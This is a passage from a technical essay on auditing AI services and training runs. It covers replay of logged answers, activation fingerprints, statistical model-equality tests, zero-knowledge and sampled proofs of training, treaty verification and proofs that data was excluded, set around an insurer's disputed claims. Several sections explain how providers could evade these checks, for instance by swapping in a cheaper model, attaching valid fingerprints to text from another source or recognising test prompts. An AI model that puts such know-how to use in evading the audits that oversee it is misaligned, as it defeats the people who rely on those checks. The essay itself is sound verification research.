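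Any of these can change a patient's result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped its models from outputting their most likely words. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters even though the models' weights were correct.

Lower precision is the hardest change to judge. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that using 8-bit numbers barely changed Llama-3-70B's score on a general knowledge test (77.8% instead of 78.2%), but the smaller Llama-3-8B's score on a maths test fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

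The insurer should therefore commit to a full description of the version:

version = hash(weights, precision, system prompt, chat template, tools, settings, routing rule).

The chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins, is easy to forget. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered the open model Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three that differed most from the reference were using an older template with an older system prompt. That probably explained much of the difference.

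### How many cases to check

If the insurer used another version for a fraction f of its cases, one random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f. All n checks miss it with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one substituted case is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks. The total number of cases hardly matters, so 300 checks give an insurer with ten million cases about the same confidence as one with ten thousand.

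The insurer must not know in advance which cases the auditor will pick, or it could use the right version only for those. It should publish the root of its log before the auditor draws the sample.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a substituted case. If it detects one only with probability d, f × d replaces f. A check that detects one substituted case in a hundred requires sampling a hundred times as many cases.

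False alarms add up in the same way. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest insurer, 300 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. So the comparison has to be very reliable, or the auditor has to tolerate a few mismatches.

### Why the same request gives different answers

In the simplest check, an auditor who holds the weights repeats a logged request and looks for exactly the same answer. This often fails even when everybody is honest. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off, the answers never matched exactly.

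The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits works out (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server is handling together). The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

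Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that a model's answers to the same prompt differ mainly because batch size varies with how busy the server is. In one of the company's tests, a model that always chose its top-ranked word gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

This looks like chance, but it mostly isn't. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of models on Nvidia GPUs and got results identical to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software let parts of a sum arrive in random order. An auditor can otherwise repeat a calculation exactly if the insurer has recorded

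1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the compressed form the server used
3. how the server divided the work among GPUs
4. the software versions
5. the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the fifth is one extra number per step. The auditor also needs the temperature and the random seed.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU, and it matched their results bit for bit in tests on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 answers from a much larger model in a day. Imitating the rounding would probably take at least ten times as many processors, which is still affordable. Checking 3,200 answers would give the auditor about a 96% chance of catching an insurer that misreported 0.1% of its cases.

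Another option is software that gives the same result at any batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced the server's output by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports very little loss with its V4 models. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that two popular server programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach, and proposes a system that applies it only to requests that need it. With such a system, an insurer could use the approach for decisions but not for its customer service chatbot.

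### Shared seeds and fingerprints

Many logs lack these details, and some auditors have to check several providers with different equipment. Auditors in these cases need a way to compare results that are close but not identical.

The auditor can feed the model the recorded request and answer together, instead of having it write a new answer, and look at which word it would have chosen at each position. One different word then no longer affects the rest of the comparison. This is also several times faster, because the model can process all the positions at once.

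Karvonen and colleagues add a shared random seed. Most server programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.31 for "declined" and 5.28 for "refused", and the insurer's letter says "refused". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.03, but it would be an unlikely explanation if the total for "refused" were 3.1. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens.

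The second approach compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. They are far too bulky to store in full, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens, and packs each set into 258 bytes. A 1,000-token refusal letter would need about 8 kilobytes. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the stored ones. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint shrinks the activations with a random projection and needs 25 to 75% less storage for the same accuracy.

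They tested both methods on three models with up to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts. These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. With false alarms held below 1%, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Change | Seed, 300 tokens | Seed, 1,000 tokens | Seed, 10,000 tokens | Fingerprint, 2 tokens | Fingerprint, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
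| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stored results for earlier text cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

One letter is enough to reveal severe compression, but the shared-seed check needs about ten letters' worth of text to reveal milder compression reliably. Fingerprints need far less text, which matters if the insurer's model outputs only a short score.

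Fingerprints have a different weakness, shown in the third row. They are evidence that the model processed a text, but not that it generated it, so a provider that controls its own server can attach valid fingerprints to text from another source. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the provider would still have to run the right model, which removes most of the savings from using a cheaper one. That is more reassuring about a company that wants to cut its computing bill than about an insurer that wants a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

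The insurer also has to commit to its fingerprints before the auditor asks for them. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) criticises an earlier scheme for computing fingerprints only after the answer, and instead has the provider commit to them with a Merkle tree.

### Setting the tolerance

Ong and colleagues' tests show how to choose a tolerance. Computers store these numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and digits for the exact value. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a short instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model. They set the limit at 38, with further limits for the digits, and in their tests the check accepted every honest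 run and rejected every run with an altered prompt or model.

A gap that wide makes the choice easy, but the gap between 16-bit and 8-bit precision was much smaller. Ong and colleagues think TOPLOC may detect that change reliably only if the auditor uses the same equipment as the provider. They also expect small changes to the prompt or the weights to be hard to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports a detection rate of 83% for TOPLOC and 96% for the new method in its own tests.

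A tolerance has to cover every set-up the auditor considers honest, and each addition makes it wider. Karvonen and colleagues found that the difference between how one widely used program and another ran Qwen3-30B-A3B was about as large as the effect of 8-bit storage. They left that program out of their main calibration because a tolerance wide enough to include it would also have accepted the 8-bit version. Someone therefore has to decide which set-ups count as version 4.2. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, called TAO, which combines mathematical limits on rounding error with differences measured on approved equipment.

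Discrepancies smaller than the tolerance go undetected, which matters mainly when a patient's score is close to the threshold. Cankaya, who is concerned with agreements between rival states, also objects that a state could hide unreported computing within the tolerance. Exact replay needs no tolerance, and I see little reason for an insurer that controls its own servers to settle for less.

### When the auditor can't have the weights

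All of these checks require someone outside the insurer to hold the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that avoids this. The provider commits to a full-precision model in advance. While answering requests, it records the scores behind each choice of token and gives the user a commitment to them. If the user turns out to be an auditor, the provider has to prove how far those scores are from the full-precision model's. The prototype produced this proof in an Intel enclave, so the auditor has to trust Intel.

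Guo and colleagues tested four models on 1,500 questions. A single check caught a smaller substitute model 42 to 99% of the time, but caught the use of 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3 to 10.3% of the time. No false alarms occurred in their tests, so they estimated by extrapolation that the false alarm rate was below one in 100,000. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, which is tolerable only because audits are rare.

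Weak checks are enough if there are many of them and the provider cheats often. If the provider substitutes 10% of its answers and a check has a 1% chance of detecting each substitution, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one. Guo and colleagues assume cheating on at least this scale, because a company would save little money by cheating less. If an insurer used 8-bit arithmetic for only 1% of its cases, and a check had a 1.3% chance of detecting it in each of those cases, the auditor would need about 23,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

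### Testing from outside

An outsider who can only send questions and read the answers has to rely on statistics. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree noticeably more often than answers from different sources, the service is probably running a different version of the model.

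With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of compression and hidden watermarks, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. The test can't show whether the cause was deliberate compression, a bug or an unusual setting.

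In harder tests of such methods by Cai and colleagues, programs trained to recognise a model by its style could not tell 8-bit models from the originals, with accuracies between 48.7 and 51.7%. Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger ones, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, it flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its words worked better, but four of the eleven providers Cai and colleagues surveyed didn't reveal any. A provider that can recognise test questions can also defeat tests that rely on known prompts.

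Newer tests are meant to catch different changes. *KBF* (2026) compares answers given without randomness. Compression seldom alters these, so a compressed version 4.2 might well pass. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) ignores small changes in temperature and detects lower precision only for some models and questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), using 16 models from ten families, also estimates what share of the answers comes from a substitute. Passing any of these tests is weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the answers sampled and doesn't certify the service.

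These tests have limited use for checking the insurer, because nobody outside has a trusted copy of version 4.2 to compare with. A regulator could instead collect answers on the day of the audit and compare them with later ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies this kind of test for any change in a service between two dates. Such a test could show that the insurer had changed something since the audit, but not which version scored a case in between.

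### From the service to one patient

Suppose the insurer decides 100,000 cases a year, and an auditor replays 300 of them exactly and finds no mismatch. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that other versions handled no more than about 1% of the cases. That is good evidence about the service overall, but 1% is 1,000 patients, and the auditor had a 0.3% chance of checking any particular patient's case.

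Sampling is even weaker if the insurer chooses which decisions to run on another model. If it did this for 50 expensive treatments, 300 random checks would find one of them only about 14% of the time. The auditor can improve the odds by sampling expensive treatments separately. If there were 500 of those, 30 checks among them would find a substitution about 96% of the time. This works only if the auditor guesses correctly where the insurer would cheat.

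The patient would learn more from a replay of her own case. If the result matches exactly and she trusts the auditor who ran it, she can conclude that version 4.2 gives the recorded score for the recorded file. But the insurer must have logged the necessary details on the day of the refusal. Without those details or a fingerprint, the auditor may have only the word "refused" to compare, and many other versions would also have produced it.

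## Proving how a model was trained

An exact replay of the patient's case can show that the weights of version 4.2 produced her score, but not which data was used to train them. The insurer's third claim is about that data. Nobody can determine how a model was trained from its weights, so the evidence has to come from the training run.

Training begins with a set of weights, usually random, and improves them in small steps. In each step the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has one weight, 2, and predicts by multiplying the input by that weight. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 5. The squared error is 1, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.06 = 1.94, and the prediction improves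 to 5.82. Training a large model means doing this for billions of weights at once, over many thousands of steps.

Each step can be written as

(W<sub>t+1</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>) = f(W<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>, d<sub>t</sub>).

W<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights before step t, and d<sub>t</sub> for the batch of data. The optimiser state s<sub>t</sub> holds whatever else the training program carries from one step to the next, such as running averages of earlier adjustments. The function f is the training code with its settings. The insurer has to commit to the starting weights, the data and f, and then prove that training with them produces the weights of version 4.2. It also has to prove that each step started from the exact weights and optimiser state that the previous step produced, because otherwise it could have trained on other data between steps.

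### The cost of proving every step

A training step takes about three times as much computing as running the model on the same data, because the computer also has to work backwards through the layers to find each weight's share of the error. A proof of the whole run has to cover this computation for every step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that proving a large run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Proofs have become much cheaper since then, but even if training proofs matched FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion.

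The gap between integer proofs and floating-point models matters more for training than for a single answer. Each training step starts from the rounded results of the last, so a run in integers ends with different weights from a run in floating point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable in a proof about an answer, but not in a proof of training, which is supposed to show what the GPUs did.

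### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved how a logistic regression model was trained. This simple kind of statistical model adds up weighted factors. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they called the work only a first step, with larger models still to come.

A year later, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which proves each training step with a method based on sum-check and combines the proofs so that each new one also confirms that the previous one was valid. The verifier therefore needs only the last proof, which is 1.36 megabytes however long the training lasted, and can check it in about a tenth of a second. But for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with ten million weights, proving each step on a batch of 16 images took 22 minutes, so proving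 10,000 steps would take five months.

Liu and Sharma (2026) report in *Training Witnesses* that another system, zkDL, proves each training step of a model with ten million weights in less than a second, but they still consider such proofs too slow for practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the error that a model with committed weights reaches on given text, but not the training steps that produced it.

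Most organisations fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. They often use a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only added pairs of thin matrices. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns holds 26 million weights, while an added pair 8 numbers wide holds only 82,000.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the first system to prove LoRA fine-tuning of large language models, *zkLoRA*, which they later renamed VeriLoRA. They tested six models on one A100 GPU. For the slowest, with 13 billion weights, proving a single step on a single example took 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 554 seconds. The verifier needed 3.7 seconds to check the proof. A thousand such steps would take over nine days, and a real step usually covers many examples.

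An insurer that had fine-tuned a bought model on a few hundred cases might accept that overhead, but the proof would cover only the fine-tuning. If the vendor had trained the original model on patient messages, the insurer could correctly prove all its own steps and its third claim would still be false. To rule that out, the insurer would need a second proof from the vendor.

### Decision trees

Many insurers and lenders often use XGBoost instead of a neural network to score data in tables, such as ages, diagnoses and amounts claimed. XGBoost is a program that builds decision trees. In each tree, a case passes through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the amount over $5,000?", and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The score is based on the sum of these numbers over perhaps a hundred trees. XGBoost builds each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

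Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, published the first zero-knowledge proof of XGBoost training. They gained much of their speed by not repeating the training inside the proof. The finished trees already exist, so it is enough to check that training on the committed data would have produced them:

1. The prover runs every training record through the finished trees, and commits to the leaf it reaches in each tree and its running score afterwards.
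2. For each tree, the proof adds up the remaining errors of the records at each leaf, then combines these totals upwards, question by question, to the top.
3. It checks that no other permitted question would have separated the records better at that point, and that the number at each leaf fits the records that reached it.

Each tree depends on the earlier trees only through the running scores, so the prover can check many trees at the same time. The proof passes if and only if the training program, run on the committed data, would have produced exactly these trees. The proof also hides the trees' shape by filling every gap with dummy questions.

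The proof for 100 trees, each up to five questions deep, took 22 minutes on a standard dataset of credit-card defaults with 30,000 customers. A medical dataset with 569 patients took almost as long, 19 minutes, because the time depends far more on the number of trees than on the number of records. The largest dataset, on forest types, took 53 minutes. All the proofs ran on one processor thread in ordinary rented servers. The researchers first had to rewrite XGBoost to use fixed-point numbers (in effect, integers with a fixed scale), and the rewritten version's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

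Proving the whole training run is practical today for an insurer with a model of this kind. The insurer can even produce the proof after a complaint, if it committed to the model and the data beforehand and trained with the fixed-point program.

Melissaris and colleagues chose an interactive method because it is fast, but it requires the prover and verifier to stay connected throughout, and the two exchanged between 52 and 154 gigabytes. As with any live exchange, a regulator who took part could be certain of the result, but the patient would have to trust the regulator. The researchers suggest a non-interactive version as future work and expect it to be slower.

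### Replaying a training transcript

For large neural networks, the practical alternative is to keep a training transcript and re-run parts of it. The transcript contains the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy.

Researchers first proposed such proofs in 2021, under the name "proof-of-learning", to settle who owns a model. The proofs had to deter only people who wanted to fake a training transcript for less than the cost of training. A company that hides its training data may be willing to spend more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, "proof-of-training-data", which has to hold against any trainer with realistic computing power.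 The paper offers a set of tests for this but states that they are not provably secure.

One of their measures limits the trainer's freedom before training starts. Someone who can choose the starting weights or the order of the data may be able to construct a false transcript that passes a replay. Choi and colleagues take both choices away by deriving them from a seed:

seed = hash(hash(d<sub>1</sub>), hash(d<sub>2</sub>), …, hash(d<sub>n</sub>), r).

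Here d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>n</sub> are the training examples, and r is a short random number that lets an honest trainer try several runs. Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one example gives a new seed and a completely different order. The trainer can't design the data to suit the order, because the order doesn't exist until the data is final. A verifier who has only the hashes of the examples can recompute the seed.

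Their other main idea is a cheap test for false checkpoints. A model fits the text it has just processed slightly better than other text, and the advantage fades as training goes on. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on this text.

If the error is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.05 on text from the latest part of the run, the memorisation is 0.15. In an honest transcript, memorisation of each piece of data should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. A checkpoint that was invented or trained on different data doesn't show this pattern.

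The researchers tested this on GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments of 1,000 steps, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The pattern became clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training. It also revealed when the trainer had skipped some of the declared data. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the examples in each segment, which takes as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original run. Re-running any segments takes more computing.

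Undeclared additions are harder to find, and they are what the patient is worried about. The memorisation test can't detect them, because the verifier has no copy of the extra text to test. Re-running the right segment reveals them. In the experiments, this worked when the trainer had secretly added 5% of data from a different source to one segment. But a verifier who re-runs three of the 18 segments at random has a one in six chance of choosing that segment. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier can see where to look, but a modest one does not. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments, and a few hundred patient messages could easily be that small.

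The verifier also has to see the data, the weights and the code, and needs hardware that can repeat the training. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier keeps all of this secret, and suggest working on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. An insurer could accept a regulator as the verifier, but not a patient. The fixed order also rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist when training starts.

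### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, closes much of this gap by moving the replay into the training run. Software on the trainer's machine records every step and repeats a few of them immediately, so nobody has to store checkpoints for a later audit. It handles each step as follows:

1. Before the step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state and a hash of the batch of data.
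2. The trainer carries out the step, and the software records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
3. It hashes these records together with the earlier ones, and the result decides whether to check this step. The tests used a probability of 1%.
4. If the answer is yes, it repeats the step from the saved weights with the declared code and data, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, adds it to a hash chain and replaces the signing key, so that nobody can use an old key to rewrite an earlier entry.

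The trainer must commit to a step's result before finding out whether the software will check it. The trainer also can't keep restarting until it gets a lucky draw, because the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The fingerprints connect one step to the next. A full cryptographic hash of billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hash the much smaller result, called a sketch. With a single direction of (½, ½, ½, ½), for example, the row (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes 5.5, and changing any one of the four weights changes this number. With k random directions, a change that doesn't show up in the sketch must alter more than k weights in the same row, so a trainer can't make a small, local change between two steps undetected. In a test where an attacker knew the sketch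 and altered the finished weights to evade it, the check caught every altered model.

The declared code also has to be short. Otherwise a trainer could hide data inside the program and truthfully declare that it had used no other data.

When the software checks 1% of the steps, its chance of catching false ones follows the same formula as for sampled cases. Liu and Sharma's measured detection rates closely matched the theory, and for added data they were far better than those of Choi and colleagues' method. But if the insurer trained on patient messages in a single undeclared step, the software would have a 99% chance of missing it. If there were 50 such steps, it would still miss all of them 61% of the time. Checking 10% of all steps would give it a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of the 50, but would require repeating a tenth of the training.

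With 1% checks, training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The finished record is large but easy to check, needing only one processor core. Liu and Sharma haven't tested models with more than about two billion weights, but no earlier system had recorded training at that scale with practical overhead.

The software holds the signing key but runs on a machine the trainer controls, which is the scheme's weak point. Liu and Sharma protect the software by obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its workings are very hard to follow. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, or alter it without breaking the chain. This is an engineering assumption with no mathematical guarantee, and anyone who extracted the key from the running program could sign a record of training that never took place.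 Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the obfuscation with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. This version doesn't need the assumption, but it is slower, and the figure of 1.19 doesn't apply to it.

The verifier needs the starting and final weights to compare them with the two ends of the chain, so a patient who sees only her score can't check anything. A trainer can keep its method and undeclared data private, but an insurer that wants to keep version 4.2 secret could only use the system with an auditor who is allowed to see the weights.

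For a single insurer, a secure enclave may be the better choice. PAL\*M, the enclave system described earlier, covers every record the enclave reads, so it would not miss one batch of patient messages, as a check based on sampling could. But it requires trusting the chipmaker, which rival states are unlikely to do.

### Verification between states

If two countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size, each will want evidence that the other is complying. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that agreements on dangerous technologies have usually relied on verification, such as inspections of nuclear plants and chemical factories. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is an exception and has no verification system. Limits on AI training currently depend on companies' own reports. For example, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic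 risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but nobody has a technical way to confirm the number.

Enclaves are a poor fit here, because a handful of companies make the chips and a state can't be sure that a rival's government hasn't influenced them. Designing special chips for verification would take six to ten years, by the researchers' estimate. Their own design, from June 2026, uses ordinary GPUs:

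1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the starting weights, the data and a detailed specification of one training step. The specification itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate results in every layer, and the developer publishes them in a hash chain.
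4. Devices that belong to the auditor copy and hash the traffic between the machines in the data centre.
5. Once a stretch of the record is fixed, the auditor chooses steps and individual numbers within them. The developer repeats the calculation from stored weights and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the record, the specification and the observed traffic.

The auditor needs the network devices because all the other evidence comes from the developer, who could otherwise publish a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never happened. The traffic gives the auditor an independent record of the real run. If a data centre isn't ready for such devices, its network cards could sign the hashes instead, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

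The proofs in the fifth step cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used. The proof system works with integers, so it splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks that the GPU rounded the result correctly. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. Freivalds' fast test for matrix products doesn't work because it adds numbers in a different order and would reject honestly computed results whose rounding differs. The auditor therefore samples single entries of each matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random entries are all correct is at most about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

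Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed for different checks on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, assuming 1,024 GPUs generate the proofs. The last column shows the number of checks they suggest for a training run of 100,000 steps.

| What the developer proves | Time | Cost of one check | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
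| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The total is $326,000, about a third of a percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. With this many checks spread over 100,000 steps, any particular step has only about a 10% chance of being checked. The design is therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones.

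That suits a limit on computing. Each proof includes a running total of the operations so far, which may not exceed the declared maximum. A developer that secretly doubled its training data would have to use undeclared examples in half its steps, and seven random checks of the inputs would expose this with 99% probability. Detecting an extra 10% of data with the same probability would take 49 checks. The auditor could detect extra steps by counting the exchanges between machines in the network traffic. The researchers estimate that the proofs needed to enforce a computing limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

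Nobody has built the whole system. The researchers estimate that it would add 2 to 10% overhead to training and that a usable prototype would take about 36 months. Most of the overhead comes from forcing the GPUs to give identical results every time, so that the developer can repeat a step exactly. The researchers found that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%, but they tested it on a seven-billion-weight model using eight GPUs, whereas training Llama 3.1 405B took 16,384. Some common ways of dividing the work within one machine would add more overhead until someone writes new software for them.

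The paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody had yet proved the backward half of a training step for a full language model in real floating-point arithmetic, and the researchers say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Faulty hardware may also cause hundreds of random calculation errors in a run of this size, and an auditor has no reliable way to tell one of them from cheating. If a check landed on such an error, an honest country could be accused of breaking a treaty.

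The design covers only the pre-training (the first and longest phase of training) of dense models, which use all their weights on every token. It doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, although many leading models now rely on at least one of these. The researchers expect to add them without starting again.

It can also verify only runs that a country declares. A secret run in a building without the auditor's devices would not appear in the record, so each side would still need another way to find out where the other keeps its GPUs.

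## Proving that certain data was left out of training

The insurer's third claim is that no patient messages were used to train version 4.2. Proving that a record was left out is harder than proving it was included, because the insurer has to account for all the training data rather than just produce the record.

"We did not train on the patient messages" can mean at least four things, in rising order of difficulty:

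1. The messages are not in the dataset the insurer committed to.
2. The insurer used no other data.
3. The dataset contains no paraphrase, summary or near-copy of the messages.
4. Nothing from the messages came in through a base model (an existing model that the insurer trained further) or through text that another model wrote.

### Proving that a record is missing from a list

With an ordinary Merkle tree, the insurer can prove that an entry is on a list, but not that an entry is missing from it. If the insurer sorts the list before building the tree, it can prove both.

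Suppose each training record has a number, and the insurer commits to records 12, 27, 41 and 60. The patient asks about record 33. The insurer sends her entries 27 and 41 and the hashes h12 and h60, and she computes:

- h12 with h27 gives the left half of the tree
- h41 with h60 gives the right half
- the left half with the right half gives the root

If her result equals the published root, 27 and 41 are both on the list. Their places in the calculation show that 27 is second and 41 is third, so nothing lies between them. In a sorted list, 33 would have to be between 27 and 41, so it is not on the list.

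This fails if the list isn't sorted. The insurer could put 33 after 60 and still show her 27 and 41 side by side. So somebody has to check that the whole list is in order. An auditor who can see the list could do it, or the insurer could give a zero-knowledge proof that every entry is larger than the one before.

Messages don't come with numbers, so the insurer would sort them by their hashes. For a dataset of about a billion (2<sup>30</sup>) records, the patient needs at most 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes. She also sees the hashes of two other records, and if one of them is a short message such as "Please call me back", she could find it by guessing. Random salts would prevent this, but then she couldn't work out where her own message belongs in the list. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by showing that two neighbouring entries lie on either side of her hash, without revealing either entry.

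The hash of a message changes completely if the insurer removes a comma or joins the message to another one. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system, which records each training step, deals with joined texts by hashing every run of a fixed number of tokens, so a verifier can find a message inside a longer document. Their public website stores these hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table in which each hash switches on several bits. The filter suits an exclusion claim because a "not found" result is reliable. If any of the bits for a message's hash is off, the recorded data doesn't contain that run of tokens. If all of them are on, other hashes may have switched them on by coincidence.

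### Proving that the insurer used nothing else

Proving that a dataset lacks the patient's messages proves little if the insurer also trained on other data. To rule that out, the insurer has to prove the whole training run, as Melissaris and colleagues do for decision trees. If a sorted tree also shows that the committed data lacks the patient's messages, the insurer has proved that training on data without them produces exactly this model.

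*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) offers a similar guarantee for the further training of a language model. The insurer commits to the data and to rules for which examples may be used. The proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the insurer uses a forbidden example, skips or reorders a step, or changes the settings. The proof allows for small errors from rounding and approximation.

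Proving every training step still takes too much computation for large models, and the methods that need less computation check only a sample of steps. Sampling works well when a violation has to be large to be worthwhile, as when a country exceeds a limit on computing or a company saves money with a cheaper model. But even a small amount of data can violate a claim that certain data was left out. A thousand patient messages fit into two training steps of 500 examples each, and checking 1% of steps would almost certainly miss both. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad step, the verifier would have to check 95% of all steps.

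In Training Witnesses, a verifier can run an exclusion query, which checks whether a sample was left out of training, only with access to both the model and the training data. Liu and Sharma call this the open-training setting. If the verifier has only the final weights, they claim protection against a narrower kind of cheating, the use of undeclared data such as test questions.

### What counts as the same message

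Suppose the patient wrote "My chest hurts when I climb the stairs", and a clerk rewrote this as "Reports chest pain on exertion" before adding it to the training data. The insurer could prove that her message is absent, but she would be unlikely to accept that it had kept its promise.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call membership in a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept". They give the example of a US court that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data. A non-technical inspector would probably search for matching strings of words, although the owners also care about paraphrases and translations. Language models can also piece together a passage from fragments when none of its word sequences appeared in the training data, so a text search can miss those cases too.

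Researchers have therefore proposed a looser definition, which Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, put into mathematical form. Choose a distance d between texts and a radius r. A message x is then absent from dataset D if

d(x, x′) > r for every record x′ in D.

With r = 0, this is the ordinary exact match. The distance could count the edits that turn one text into the other, measure how many word sequences they share, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Comparing embeddings might detect the clerk's version, but the other two methods probably wouldn't.

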